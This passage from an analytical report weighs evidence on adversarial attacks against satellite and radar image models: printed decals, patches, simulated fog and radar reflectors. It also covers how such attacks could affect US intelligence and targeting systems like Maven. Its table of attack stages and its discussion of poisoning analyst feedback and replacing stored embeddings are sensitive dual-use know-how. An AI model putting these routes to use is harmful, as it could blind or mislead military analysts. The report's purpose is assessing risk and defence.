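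An attack's success rate on MSTAR therefore does not measure how much harm it would do in a city, where the classifier might already be wrong four times out of five. A defence's accuracy on MSTAR does not prove that the network has learned to recognise the vehicle, since it may have learned to recognise the grass instead. The images are also already cropped around a target, whereas a working system must first find the vehicle in a wide scene. The warp separates vehicle from background neatly because every vehicle is in the middle of its image.

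Comparisons within a study are more useful. Optimised reflectors were more effective than random ones on the same images and network, and that difference is less likely than the 69% figure to be an artefact of the dataset.

### Radar foundation models

In December 2026, three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no adversarial attack on SARATR-X or any other foundation model for radar images, so this report has no direct evidence on whether such models resist attack. One further arXiv search, limited to papers since June 2025, found no attack on encoders that take both radar and optical images, such as TerraMind, but a single search could easily have missed a paper.

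The existing robustness results concern noise and changes in viewing angle or vehicle equipment, and they do not imply resistance to adversarial perturbations. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls its model robust because it coped with changes in viewing angle and in the vehicles' equipment. With five training images per class, the model scored 98.9% on MSTAR images taken from a new elevation angle and 78.3% on vehicles in a new configuration. The Chinese institute AIRCAS announced SARCLIP, a radar model trained on captioned images, in January 2026 and describes a component that makes it more robust to noise.

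Reliance on the background is the weakness most likely to carry over from the smaller networks, because SARATR-X already shows signs of it. Its accuracy collapsed when the scenes changed, and in the earlier test with erased vehicles, it learned more from the background than a network pretrained on photographs did.

Attacks on the public encoder are also plausible, because Li and colleagues released SARATR-X's weights. When Liu and colleagues adapted transformers, the model family that includes SARATR-X, they kept some of the early layers frozen because updating every layer led to overfitting. If a classifier were built from SARATR-X in this way, its frozen layers would match the public copy exactly. Zheng and colleagues found that the early layers were the easiest to disturb in a masked autoencoder for everyday photographs, and SARATR-X was trained with a similar masking method. SARATR-X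 also started from ImageNet weights, so a perturbation built on the original ImageNet network might keep some of its effect, though training on radar images will have changed the weights.

The transfer of attacks from small radar classifiers is harder to predict. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* cites earlier work in which perturbations transferred well between different radar networks. *MAS-PD* describes a transfer attack designed for transformers, and *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* studies attackers who have only synthetic radar images. But networks trained on the same few thousand MSTAR images may share weaknesses that a model trained on 14 datasets does not have. Repeating the reflector simulation with SARATR-X in place of AConvNet could settle part of this with little effort, since the method works with any classifier.

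The vehicle experiments provide much less evidence about encoders that combine radar and optical images. Many of these encoders use Sentinel-1 images, whose pixels of about 10 m are too coarse to show a vehicle's pattern of bright points. An attacker who edits the radar file could still distort the shared embedding, though a clean optical image of the same place might offset the distortion. To test this, researchers would need to attack the same scenes three times, altering only the radar image, only the optical image, and then both.

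## Physical trials and the limits set by the camera

The reflectors that fooled radar classifiers existed only in simulation, but for ordinary cameras, researchers have printed patches, attached them to vehicles and photographed them from above. The patches had large effects in one trial and none in another, and a third trial was too small to be conclusive. The trials used drones, a tall building and scale models, so none tested a satellite image.

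### From the printer to the camera

A pattern changes several times between the attacker's computer and the camera's image file, starting when it is printed. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of printing on decals for vehicle roofs by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median colour error was 14.4 on a scale where most people can barely notice a difference of 1, and average saturation fell by 46%.

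They then optimised one decal with evenly spaced digital colours and another with only the colours their printer could produce. Over three runs of each, the printable decal did better against three of six standard segmentation models. It did worse against two of four object detectors and against CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a text prompt names. The other results showed no clear difference. A printer's limited colours therefore don't reliably protect a model.

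In simulation, the printable decal's success rate against one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, varied only from 11% to 17% with the time of day. Viewing angle had a larger effect, with the success rate falling from 29% with the camera pointing almost straight down to zero at more than 60° from vertical. At 60°, a flat decal appears half as deep as it does from directly above. Czaja and colleagues point out that attackers may not care about extreme angles, because such images are harder to analyse anyway.

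The atmosphere affects satellite images much more than images from low-flying drones. Haze blocks some of the light from the ground and adds scattered light of its own. If a pattern's bright and dark parts reflect 80% and 10% of the light, and haze lets 80% of that reflected light through, the difference between them falls from 70 percentage points to 56. Trials with a drone at 60 m can't test this effect because there is too little air between the camera and the ground.

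### How many pixels an object fills

A 2 m object fills very different numbers of pixels in drone and satellite images:

| Image | Ground sample distance | Pixels across | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone camera, 40 m up | 5.6 cm | 36 | 1,276 |
| Sharp commercial satellite image | 30 cm | 7 | 44 |
| Sentinel-2, sharpest bands | 10 m | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark stripe. The object could therefore show about 18 pairs of stripes in the drone image, three in the commercial satellite image and none in the Sentinel-2 image. Blur from the lens and the atmosphere reduces these numbers further.

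Shrestha and colleagues' simulation suggests how quickly an attack weakens as each pixel covers more ground. The table shows the success rate of a 2 m decal against SegFormer-B0 when the camera points nearly straight down. The pixel counts follow from the camera's focal length.

| Altitude | Pixels across the decal | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 | 69.1 |
| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 | 18.2 |
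| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 | 6.7 |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 | 3.6 |

Each rate comes from only 55 to 68 images of three vehicles, but the trend is steep. At 30 cm resolution, the same decal would span far fewer pixels than in any of these tests.

This does not prove that models reading commercial satellite images are safe. The researchers designed the decal for 5.6 cm pixels, whereas someone attacking a satellite system would use a coarser pattern. Larger pixels limit the detail in the pattern, but they also leave the model with less detail for recognising the vehicle. A pattern spanning 36 pixels at 30 cm per pixel would be 10.7 m wide, which is too big for a car but would fit on many roofs.

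In a Sentinel-2 image, a 2 m square panel fills 4% of one pixel. If the ground reflects 20% of the light and the panel reflects 80%, the panel raises that pixel's reflectance by 0.024. This is slightly more than the 0.019 that a digital budget of 16/255 allows when the model reads reflectances from 0 to 0.3. But the attacker would need a separate panel for each pixel. Changing every pixel in a 224 by 224 image, which covers 5 km², would take about 50,000 panels. A physical attack on Sentinel-2 would therefore have to alter the land on a large scale, as in the cloud-detector study, whose painted pattern would have covered 4 km².

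These limits come from the camera and apply to any model that reads its images. An attacker who edits the image file avoids them.

### What a plain decal does

A decal can cause model errors simply by covering part of a vehicle. To measure how much the optimised pattern adds to this effect, researchers need a control decal of the same size, in the same place, with an unoptimised pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues used such a control in 2,534 computer-generated images of three vehicles. They tested eleven models, including CLIPSeg with three prompts, for a total of thirteen victim conditions. An attack counted as successful if the model failed on a vehicle that it had found without a decal. The table gives success rates in per cent and leaves out one CLIPSeg prompt with which the model found no vehicles even without a decal.

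| Model | Task | Optimised decal | Plain decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8 | 17.3 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7 | 0.1 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Segmentation | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Segmentation | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Segmentation | 43.3 | 32.6 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Segmentation | 42.1 | 37.0 |
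| RetinaNet | Detection | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FCOS | Detection | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 4.1 | 3.7 |

A plain decal caused most of CLIPSeg's failures, so without this control the model would look highly vulnerable to the optimised pattern. For the four detectors, the plain decal accounts for 38% to 92% of the success rate. DeepLabv3 has the highest rate, but it had found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place.

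The attackers had full access to SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, and the other results come from transfer attacks. Even with full access, the optimised decal barely outperformed the plain one on RetinaNet, though the attack may have been weak. When the researchers fixed a flaw in a separate white-box attack on UPerNet-Swin-T, its success rate rose from 0.5% to 5.9%. They report no similar fix for the detectors.

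A decal that has to work on many vehicles is also much weaker than one designed for a single image. On 24 images, SegFormer-B0 lost 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal when the researchers optimised a new pattern for each image without printing limits. It lost 6.5% with a single pattern for all vehicles, still without printing limits, and 3% with the printable decal. Pictures in which a whole vehicle disappears from a model's output may therefore come from attacks that nobody could reuse on the next satellite pass.

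### A physical test with no successes

For their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from close by fills as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from a drone, so it could stand in for one. The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, under three kinds of lighting. In 21 pairs, the equivalent altitude fell within the simulated range, and RetinaNet detected the vehicle in every photograph from those pairs, with or without the decal.

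If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 21 failures, the bound is 0.133. The researchers compared it with a simulated rate of 0.121. Because the simulated rate is lower, the test does not rule out that the decal works as well on a real object as in simulation.

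The evidence is weaker than the bound suggests, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always gave the same result, there were effectively only seven trials. The bound would then be 0.35, and a decal with a true success rate of 0.121 would have a 40% chance of failing all seven.

The rate of 0.121 also seems high for this detector. RetinaNet's simulated rate was 0.051 overall, and none of the four detectors exceeded 0.11 at any viewing angle. If the decal worked as well as in simulation, at a rate of 0.051, even 21 independent trials would produce no successes a third of the time.

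The decal succeeded once, in a pair that the researchers excluded because its equivalent altitude was lower than any in the simulation. RetinaNet's confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.36, below the threshold of 0.5. This fits the simulated trend of stronger effects at close range, but the two usable close-range pairs are too few to estimate a success rate.

The researchers could not run a physical test on segmentation, the task on which the decal had worked best in simulation, because the segmentation model outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. Scale models cannot reproduce a thick layer of air, a moving aircraft or the surface of a full-sized vehicle. The researchers estimate that they would need about 100 usable pairs to reliably detect a rate of 0.121.

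### Why one outdoor trial succeeded and another failed

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author also led the study of paint and cloud detectors. The team filmed three real cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, and designed the adversarial patches using earlier images of the same street and car park.

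The team measured how much each patch lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present. Roof patches lowered it by 66% to 80% in the street, and by 79%, 49% and 25% for the three cars in the car park. Strips laid on the ground around the car lowered it by 57% for one car and 25% for another.

A car can still be detected after its score falls. A 25% reduction, for example, would take a score of 0.9 to about 0.67, which is above the team's detection threshold of 0.5. Random patterns also lowered the scores, by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, although Du and colleagues tested those only digitally. The printed roof patches lowered scores much more than random patterns did in the street, but no more than random patterns did for two of the three cars in the car park.

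In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that printed patches had no effect on four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. They attached patches to a Jeep, placed others on the ground and filmed from a drone in the California desert. Across 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

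The same patches had worked digitally. On one set of drone images, the smaller patch lowered the detection score from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. Digitally inserted patches also worked on the desert footage, and printed ones caused false detections in close-up phone pictures. The failure therefore seems to come from the conditions of the drone footage.

The three physical tests differed in almost every respect:

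| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Patch size | 1.2 × 0.8 m on the roof, or strips around the car | 1.2 × 1.2 m in the main tests | Equivalent to 2 × 2 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Images used to design the patch | The trial sites | Other places | A simulated city |
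| Result | Confidence fell by 25% to 80% | No frame worked | 0 of 21 pairs worked |

Patch size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the roof patch in the successful trial was the smallest. Altitude probably explains some of it, because a patch looks two to three times as wide from 40–60 m as from 122 m.

A mismatch in scale probably mattered more. Hartnett and colleagues designed one patch to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30 cm pixels, or 48 m on the ground, but printed it 1.2 m wide. If their drone camera had the same field of view as the one in the decal simulation, the printed patch would have been about 11 pixels wide from 122 m. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its intended size was enough to cancel its effect. The researchers designed only one patch to tolerate resizing, and only between half and double its original size, far short of the roughly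 fifteenfold reduction in this example.

Du and colleagues made their patches much more likely to work by matching them to the size, rotation and lighting expected at a known site. This is realistic if the attacker knows which detector, camera and location the operator will use. The choice of detector may also affect how well a patch works, but no physical test compared detectors under the same conditions.

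None of the three teams reports photographing a printed random pattern as a control. A clearer trial would use a drone climbing from 40 m to 120 m to film an optimised patch and a random one of the same size on the same vehicle, then run several detectors on the footage.

### A later study with the same physical results

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a positive trial of printed patches on three cars in a side street and a car park, but it should not count as an independent trial. Its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores match those in their earlier study, as do the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames. Shrestha and colleagues do count it as an independent trial, citing it alongside the desert trial as evidence of a gap between digital and physical results.

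Woo and Lee's digital results are new and include random patterns as controls. The table shows YOLOv3's detection score on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 56.2 without a patch.

| Position | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 |

They conclude that the optimised patterns, and not the mere presence of a patch, caused most of the damage. This is true for the two-sided design, where the random pattern caused 17 of the 45 points lost, but not for the roof, where the random pattern alone caused 36 of 50.

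The choice of measure also affects the conclusion about weather. Du and colleagues found that preparing patches for simulated rain, fog and snow made them less effective at lowering the detector's confidence. Woo and Lee found the same, but in their results the preparation also slightly increased the damage to the overall detection score. Neither team tested these weather effects outdoors.

### What simulated fog establishes

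FogFool, an attack that Zhuang and colleagues published in April 2026, is entirely digital. It blends computer-generated fog into an image file, so that each pixel is 60% fog and 40% original image. It then adjusts the fog for each image to make a classifier fail.

Zhuang and colleagues generated the fog using three networks and tested it on five others. The average transfer rate was 83.7% on NWPU-RESISC45, a large set of overhead scenes, and 51.6% on the smaller UCM set. The table compares FogFool with the best of seven ordinary transfer attacks on each network, in per cent.

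| Victim | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, best other attack | UCM, FogFool | UCM, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 74.6 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 19.4 |
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet101 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| DenseNet201 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 56.5 | 62.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 71.0 |

Most of FogFool's advantage comes from AlexNet, the oldest network. On UCM, other attacks did better on three of the five victim networks. AlexNet may perform badly in any fog, but the transfer tests did not include unoptimised fog as a control. In a separate test, most networks kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy in plain fog of this density, so the fog alone cannot explain the high transfer rates.

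The optimised part of FogFool's fog is faint. The attack takes 20 steps, each changing the fog pattern by at most one brightness level. The pattern makes up 80% of the fog layer, which makes up 60% of the image, so the total adjustment is at most 20 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 9.6 levels out of 255. The fog also reduces the scene's contrast to 40% of its original value. FogFool therefore works much like an ordinary small perturbation added to a washed-out image.

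To reproduce FogFool's perturbation outdoors, an attacker would have to control the fog's brightness in each pixel to within about 4% of the full range at the moment the camera passed. Each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground in UCM images. The method can also adjust each colour separately, whereas real fog looks nearly white or grey. The paper therefore provides no evidence that a physical fog attack is feasible.

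FogFool is more relevant to attackers who can edit the image file, because an operator may mistake the fog for bad weather. After a denoising step, FogFool still succeeded on 68% of images against one network, compared with 23% to 24% for two standard attacks. Its lead was much smaller against another network after JPEG compression, where it succeeded on 30% of images and the standard attacks on 28% and 22%.

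### The encoders in these trials

None of these trials is known to have used a satellite-pretrained encoder. The detectors in all the patch and decal studies were pretrained on COCO, a set of labelled everyday photographs. The standard segmentation models in the decal study were pretrained on ADE20K, another general-purpose set. Zhuang and colleagues started from pretrained networks but did not say which images had been used to train them.

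No physical trial shows whether Prithvi or Clay would resist a printed pattern. At Prithvi's pretraining resolution of 30 m, a 2 m square decal would cover less than half a per cent of one pixel. But Clay also accepts aerial images with 0.5 m pixels, in which the decal would be four pixels wide.

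## What encoder failures would mean for intelligence and targeting

A wrong label that does no harm in a laboratory test could hide an aircraft from an intelligence analyst or put a civilian lorry on a list of possible targets. The damage would depend on where intelligence agencies use these models, who can alter the images and how closely people check the results. Most of the public evidence on this comes from the United States.

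### How the US military uses AI on overhead images

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for US forces and policymakers. Since January 2023, NGA has run the image-analysis part of Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven's models find and label objects in images and video and flag unusual activity for analysts.

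In *National Security Space Programs*, the agency's deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress that Maven had more than 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections. Military commands had reported that it cut the time to find an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Automated tools for tasks such as change detection were doing about 30% of basic analytic work. Markham gave figures for speed and workload but no error rates.

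A related product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, shows the detections on a map with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that when a model finds a possible target in satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it. A user can check the label, compare the weapons available and order a strike without leaving the software. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses the system, and CSIS adds that NATO allies do too.

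CSIS also reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but does not report how many of those targets a model had found in an image. A former senior defence official denies that AI was running the war in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

NGA also buys finished analysis from companies, and a customer who buys detections this way may not know which encoder produced them. Maxar (2025) announced an order for automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites. The Washington Times (2026) reported a $5.3 million contract for Vantor (called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025) to detect changes on the ground. According to Defense Daily, an NGA official told a conference that 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded so far under Luno,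 the agency's programme for buying unclassified analysis, used some form of AI. *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026) reported that the agency asked industry in July 2026 for automated change detection covering the whole world.

### Whether foundation models are in use

The clearest evidence that a geospatial foundation model is on offer for intelligence work is an announcement from a supplier, Vantor (2026). The company said it could install Google's Earth AI image models on classified networks with no outside connection and retrain them on a customer's own images. It did not name any government agency that had bought such a system.

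NGA's own statements mostly concern plans. The agency's director at the time described the models it meant to assess as visual transformers, the architecture behind most recent encoders, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). Another official told SpaceNews that NGA planned to fine-tune foundation models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on its own data. In May 2026, Markham said the agency lacked both the time and the expertise to build frontier models itself, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

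Large language models are already part of the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, they answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections made by other models. If those detections are wrong, a language model could produce a convincing account of enemy activity from them without processing any images.

Neither NGA nor CSIS names the encoder behind Maven's image detectors. It could be task-specific, general-purpose or pretrained on satellite imagery, so any claim that an attack on Prithvi or Clay would disable Maven is speculation. However, the supply of foundation models for this work is growing. In December 2026, *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) announced an open toolkit for building such models and adapting them to new tasks. Planet Labs, which runs imaging satellites, and the defence contractors Leidos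 and MITRE were exploring its use.

### From the satellite to a decision

The satellite's operator receives the image data, corrects it and fits it to a map grid. The image then goes into an archive, and a detector processes it. An analyst reviews the detections, and a commander may decide to act on them. The table lists what an attacker could change in this process.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
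|---|---|---|
| The scene | Paint, covers, decoys, radar reflectors | The ground itself, plus a surrogate model if the pattern is optimised |
| Processing by the operator | Any pixel value in any band | Permission to change files at the company, a surrogate, and knowledge of later resampling |
| The archive | The same, including old reference images | Permission to change the master copy, plus a surrogate |
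| Training | Images, labels or the encoder's weights | A contributor's account, or control of a supplier |
| The detector | Nothing directly, but queries help in designing an attack | An account on the system, or a stolen copy of the weights |
| The list of detections | Entries added or deleted | Permission to change the database, but no knowledge of the model |

An adversary with no computer access can attack only at the stage in the first row, where pixel size and the behaviour of materials limit what is possible. Radar is also exposed at this stage, since a jammer can spoil a radar image for both people and software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites a 2023 report of strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea.

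Many people can view images without being able to alter them. Markham says one NGA service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025 and has over 400,000 users. NGA (2025) describes a smaller store with nearly 200 terabytes of commercial images, where over 200 users from government, industry and universities can also train and deploy models. Viewing access would still help an attacker, who could train a surrogate model on the same kind of data as the victim model.

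Attackers can also target training. *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Rao, Mai and Gao, 2023) lists poisoned fine-tuning data, misleading user feedback and the theft of weights from a central server among the risks. NGA wants to feed more of its analysts' corrections back into its models. This should improve accuracy, but someone with an analyst's account could use it to gradually train a model to miss something.

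A closed network stops outsiders from querying the detector, which rules out attacks that estimate the gradient from its outputs. Transfer attacks need no queries, so the closed network does not stop them if the altered image can enter by the normal route.

If the detector runs on the satellite, nobody on the ground can edit the image before the model reads it. However, if the satellite sends down only its detections to save time, there is no image on the ground to check them against. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports a demonstration of image recognition in orbit, and NVIDIA's toolkit is also meant for use on satellites.

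An intruder who can change files has simpler options than an adversarial perturbation. They could paint over an aircraft with an image editor, swap in last week's picture or delete the detection from the database. The advantage of a perturbation is that it leaves the aircraft visible, so an analyst who opens the file finds nothing wrong with it. But the analyst will also see the aircraft, which limits the attack.

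### Embeddings that arrive without an image

Some users of satellite data work with embeddings and never handle an image. AlphaEarth Foundations, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025), turns a large volume of satellite data into embeddings that anyone can download. Each embedding has 64 numbers and describes one place in one year.

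Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, gathered 12.1 million AlphaEarth embeddings covering the continental United States. They built an AI agent that answers questions about a place by looking up locations with similar embeddings. Access to the embeddings raised the average quality of its answers from 3.03 to 3.79 out of 5, so the agent evidently relied on them, and false embeddings would probably have misled it.

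Someone attacking such a system through pixels would have to alter the source images before Google processed them. An attacker without AlphaEarth's weights would also need a surrogate model. A yearly embedding draws on many images, so altering one may have little effect. If 40 images counted equally, each would supply 2.5% of the information, but a network may weight them unequally. A yearly embedding also cannot show where an aircraft is parked today, so the more likely targets are slow changes such as construction, deforestation or a new road.

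An attacker needs no gradients to overwrite stored embeddings. They could replace the embedding of a new missile site with one copied from nearby farmland. A copy would probably be more convincing than an invented embedding, because Rahman and colleagues found that arithmetic on the embeddings works badly. A shift that means "wetter" in one region may mean something else in another, and shifted embeddings often failed to match places with the intended properties. A copied embedding describes a real place, so its 64 numbers would not look odd.

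A user who has only embeddings has little chance of noticing either attack. They would have to obtain the original images before they could look at them, compress them or run a second model on them, and they could recompute the embeddings only with access to the encoder.

### Tyres, decoys and fabricated images

Deception in war rarely needs machine learning. A decoy is a false object, such as an inflatable tank, and a fabricated image shows a scene that no camera recorded. A detector that labels a convincing inflatable tank as a tank has classified the image correctly, so training it to resist adversarial perturbations would not help it recognize the decoy.

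The best-known wartime case involving image-reading software is harder to classify. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were protection against drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of how to confuse computer vision. She explained that a model that recognises an aircraft from above may not recognise one with tyres covering its wings.

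Moore's explanation is plausible, but she is an American official describing a Russian practice, and her account does not establish what the Russians intended or how often the tyres worked. If she is right, the tyres were a crude attack on a model. They hide part of the aircraft and break up its outline, much as a plain decal does on a vehicle, and arranging them does not require a model's gradients. A developer could respond by adding pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training data.

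Fabricated images caused more public alarm in 2026. On 30 July, Google Earth added a feature that generated AI satellite pictures of real places from users' descriptions. NPR's reporters easily produced pictures of fires at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal and of a flooded US Capitol, as described in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Google withdrew the feature the next day. It said the generated images carried a watermark and were not visible to other Google Earth users, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that few people will check a shocking picture for a watermark.

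A model that detects a fire in the fake Kharg Island picture is correct about what the picture shows, so the defence is to check where the file came from. NPR reports that fake images of a damaged US base in Bahrain circulated early in the war with Iran. Real satellite images later showed different damage to the base. The Federation of American Scientists expects fabricated images to sway public opinion more than targeting. This seems right for agencies that receive images directly from satellite operators, but less so for analysts who work from pictures posted online.

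Software that screens images for manipulation is weakest against adversarial perturbations, which are subtle changes to pixels. Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, tested whether 20 models, some pretrained on satellite images, could tell authentic images from three kinds of altered ones. The models generally recognised generated content and adversarial patches, but had the most trouble telling perturbed images from authentic ones. They also did worse on unfamiliar versions of the manipulations and on images from other sources.

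### Two sensors that fail together

Analysts often compare an optical image with a radar one. The second sensor can also protect against attack, provided the two detectors fail independently. In that case, the share of targets that both miss is

share missed by the optical detector × share missed by the radar detector.

As a hypothetical example of how quickly this protection can disappear, suppose the optical detector finds 90% of targets and the radar detector finds 80%.

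| Situation | Optical finds (%) | Radar finds (%) | Both miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 80 | 10% of 20% = 2 |
| Attack weakens optical only | 30 | 80 | 70% of 20% = 14 |
| Shared weakness affects both | 30 | 40 | 70% of 60% = 42 |

Out of 1,000 targets, the pair of detectors would miss 20 without an attack, 140 if the attack affected one of them and 420 if it affected both.

The last row still assumes that, under attack, the two detectors miss targets independently of each other. If the optical detector also missed every target that the radar detector missed, the pair would miss 60% of targets.

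Testing each detector separately can hide this problem. Suppose an adversary protects half of their vehicles with an attack that affects both detectors, as in the last row. Each detector then misses 40% of all vehicles. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss 16%, but the true figure is 22%, the average of 42% for protected vehicles and 2% for unprotected ones. The failures cluster on the protected vehicles, which are probably the ones the adversary values most.

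A shared encoder could cause such clustering. In The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Must Build the Ultimate Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, Mark Munsell, a former NGA director of data and digital innovation, proposes a single model for optical images, radar images and text. The model would give nearly the same embedding to a radar image of a T-72 tank, an optical image of one and a written report about one. This would make searching much easier, but anyone who obtained the weights could simultaneously look for weaknesses in how the model processes each sensor's data.

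Sharing weights does not by itself raise the 14% to 42%. If the detectors read their images separately, changing the optical file leaves the radar file untouched, so the attacker has to alter both. In a physical attack, paint that changes an optical image may not affect a radar echo. The danger is greater if the model merges both images into one embedding before making a decision, because altering one file could then distort the only output, unless the clean image offsets the damage.

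The order in which an agency uses its sensors can matter more than the encoder. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven began as a way to "tip and cue the right systems", meaning that a detection directs attention to a place worth a closer look. If a radar satellite looks only where the optical detector has raised an alert, it cannot recover a target that the optical detector missed. In the example, the pair would miss at least 10% of targets without an attack and at least 70% with one, however good the radar detector was.

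### False detections and the limits of human review

Attackers may also want a model to detect objects that are not there. In 2024, NGA's director warned that mistakes in identifying objects could mean the United States has to apologise. A false detection can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, and many false detections can make the real ones hard to find.

If 100 of 100,000 image tiles contain a target, a detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles produces 999 false detections. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each flagged tile needs about nine hours to review them all, and one in twelve contains a target. If an attack raises the false-detection rate to 5%, the review takes 42 hours and only one flagged tile in 57 contains a target.

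A second sensor can reduce missed targets or false detections, but not both at once. If the agency accepts a detection only when both sensors agree, and the radar detector also has an independent false-detection rate of 1%, about 10 false detections remain. The pair then finds only 72 of the 100 targets, or 24 if an attack cuts the optical detector's detection rate to 30%. If the agency accepts a detection from either sensor, the pair finds 98 targets but produces nearly 2,000 false detections. An adversary who knows which rule the agency follows can choose the kind of error that does more damage.

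Human review catches false detections much better than missed ones. CSIS stresses that analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, and an analyst has a good chance of recognising a tractor that the model has labelled as a target. But a target the model missed has no label to check. Vantor suggests using embeddings as a "coarse filter" that narrows a wide area before better models or people look at it. This saves a great deal of work, but anything an attacker causes the filter to discard may never reach a person.

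Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. In 2025, NGA's director said that one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS cites an assessment in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Smaller teams cost less and work faster, but fewer people look at each image.

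Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each, since planners may have chosen many of them weeks earlier and several teams can work at once. There are no public figures for how long analysts take to review a detection or how often they reject one, so it is hard to know how much protection human review provides.

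### How much a shared encoder adds to the risk

Open encoders could create a common point of failure because a few providers supply many users, and NGA has said it will depend on industry for its most advanced models. An attacker could download an encoder that several contractors share and prepare against all of them at once. Customers who buy from two suppliers for safety may unknowingly get the same weakness from both. An attacker could also practise on a public encoder indefinitely without alerting anyone.

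The risk may well be more modest. An outsider doesn't know which encoder an agency uses or how heavily the agency has retrained it. Most pixel attacks require write access to files on protected systems, and anyone with that access has simpler ways to cause harm. Physical attacks work poorly when a vehicle spans only a few pixels. A commander with 179 data sources may also learn of an aircraft the encoder missed from another source, such as an intercepted radio message.

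These protections are weaker than they look if several of them depend on the same detection. Having many data sources does not help if analysts consult them only after a model raises an alert. Keeping the encoder secret helps only until an insider, a contractor's advertisement or a job posting reveals it. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop doubted that the Pentagon knew how secure the Maven Smart System was and suspected that haste had left flaws in it, but offered no evidence of a particular flaw.

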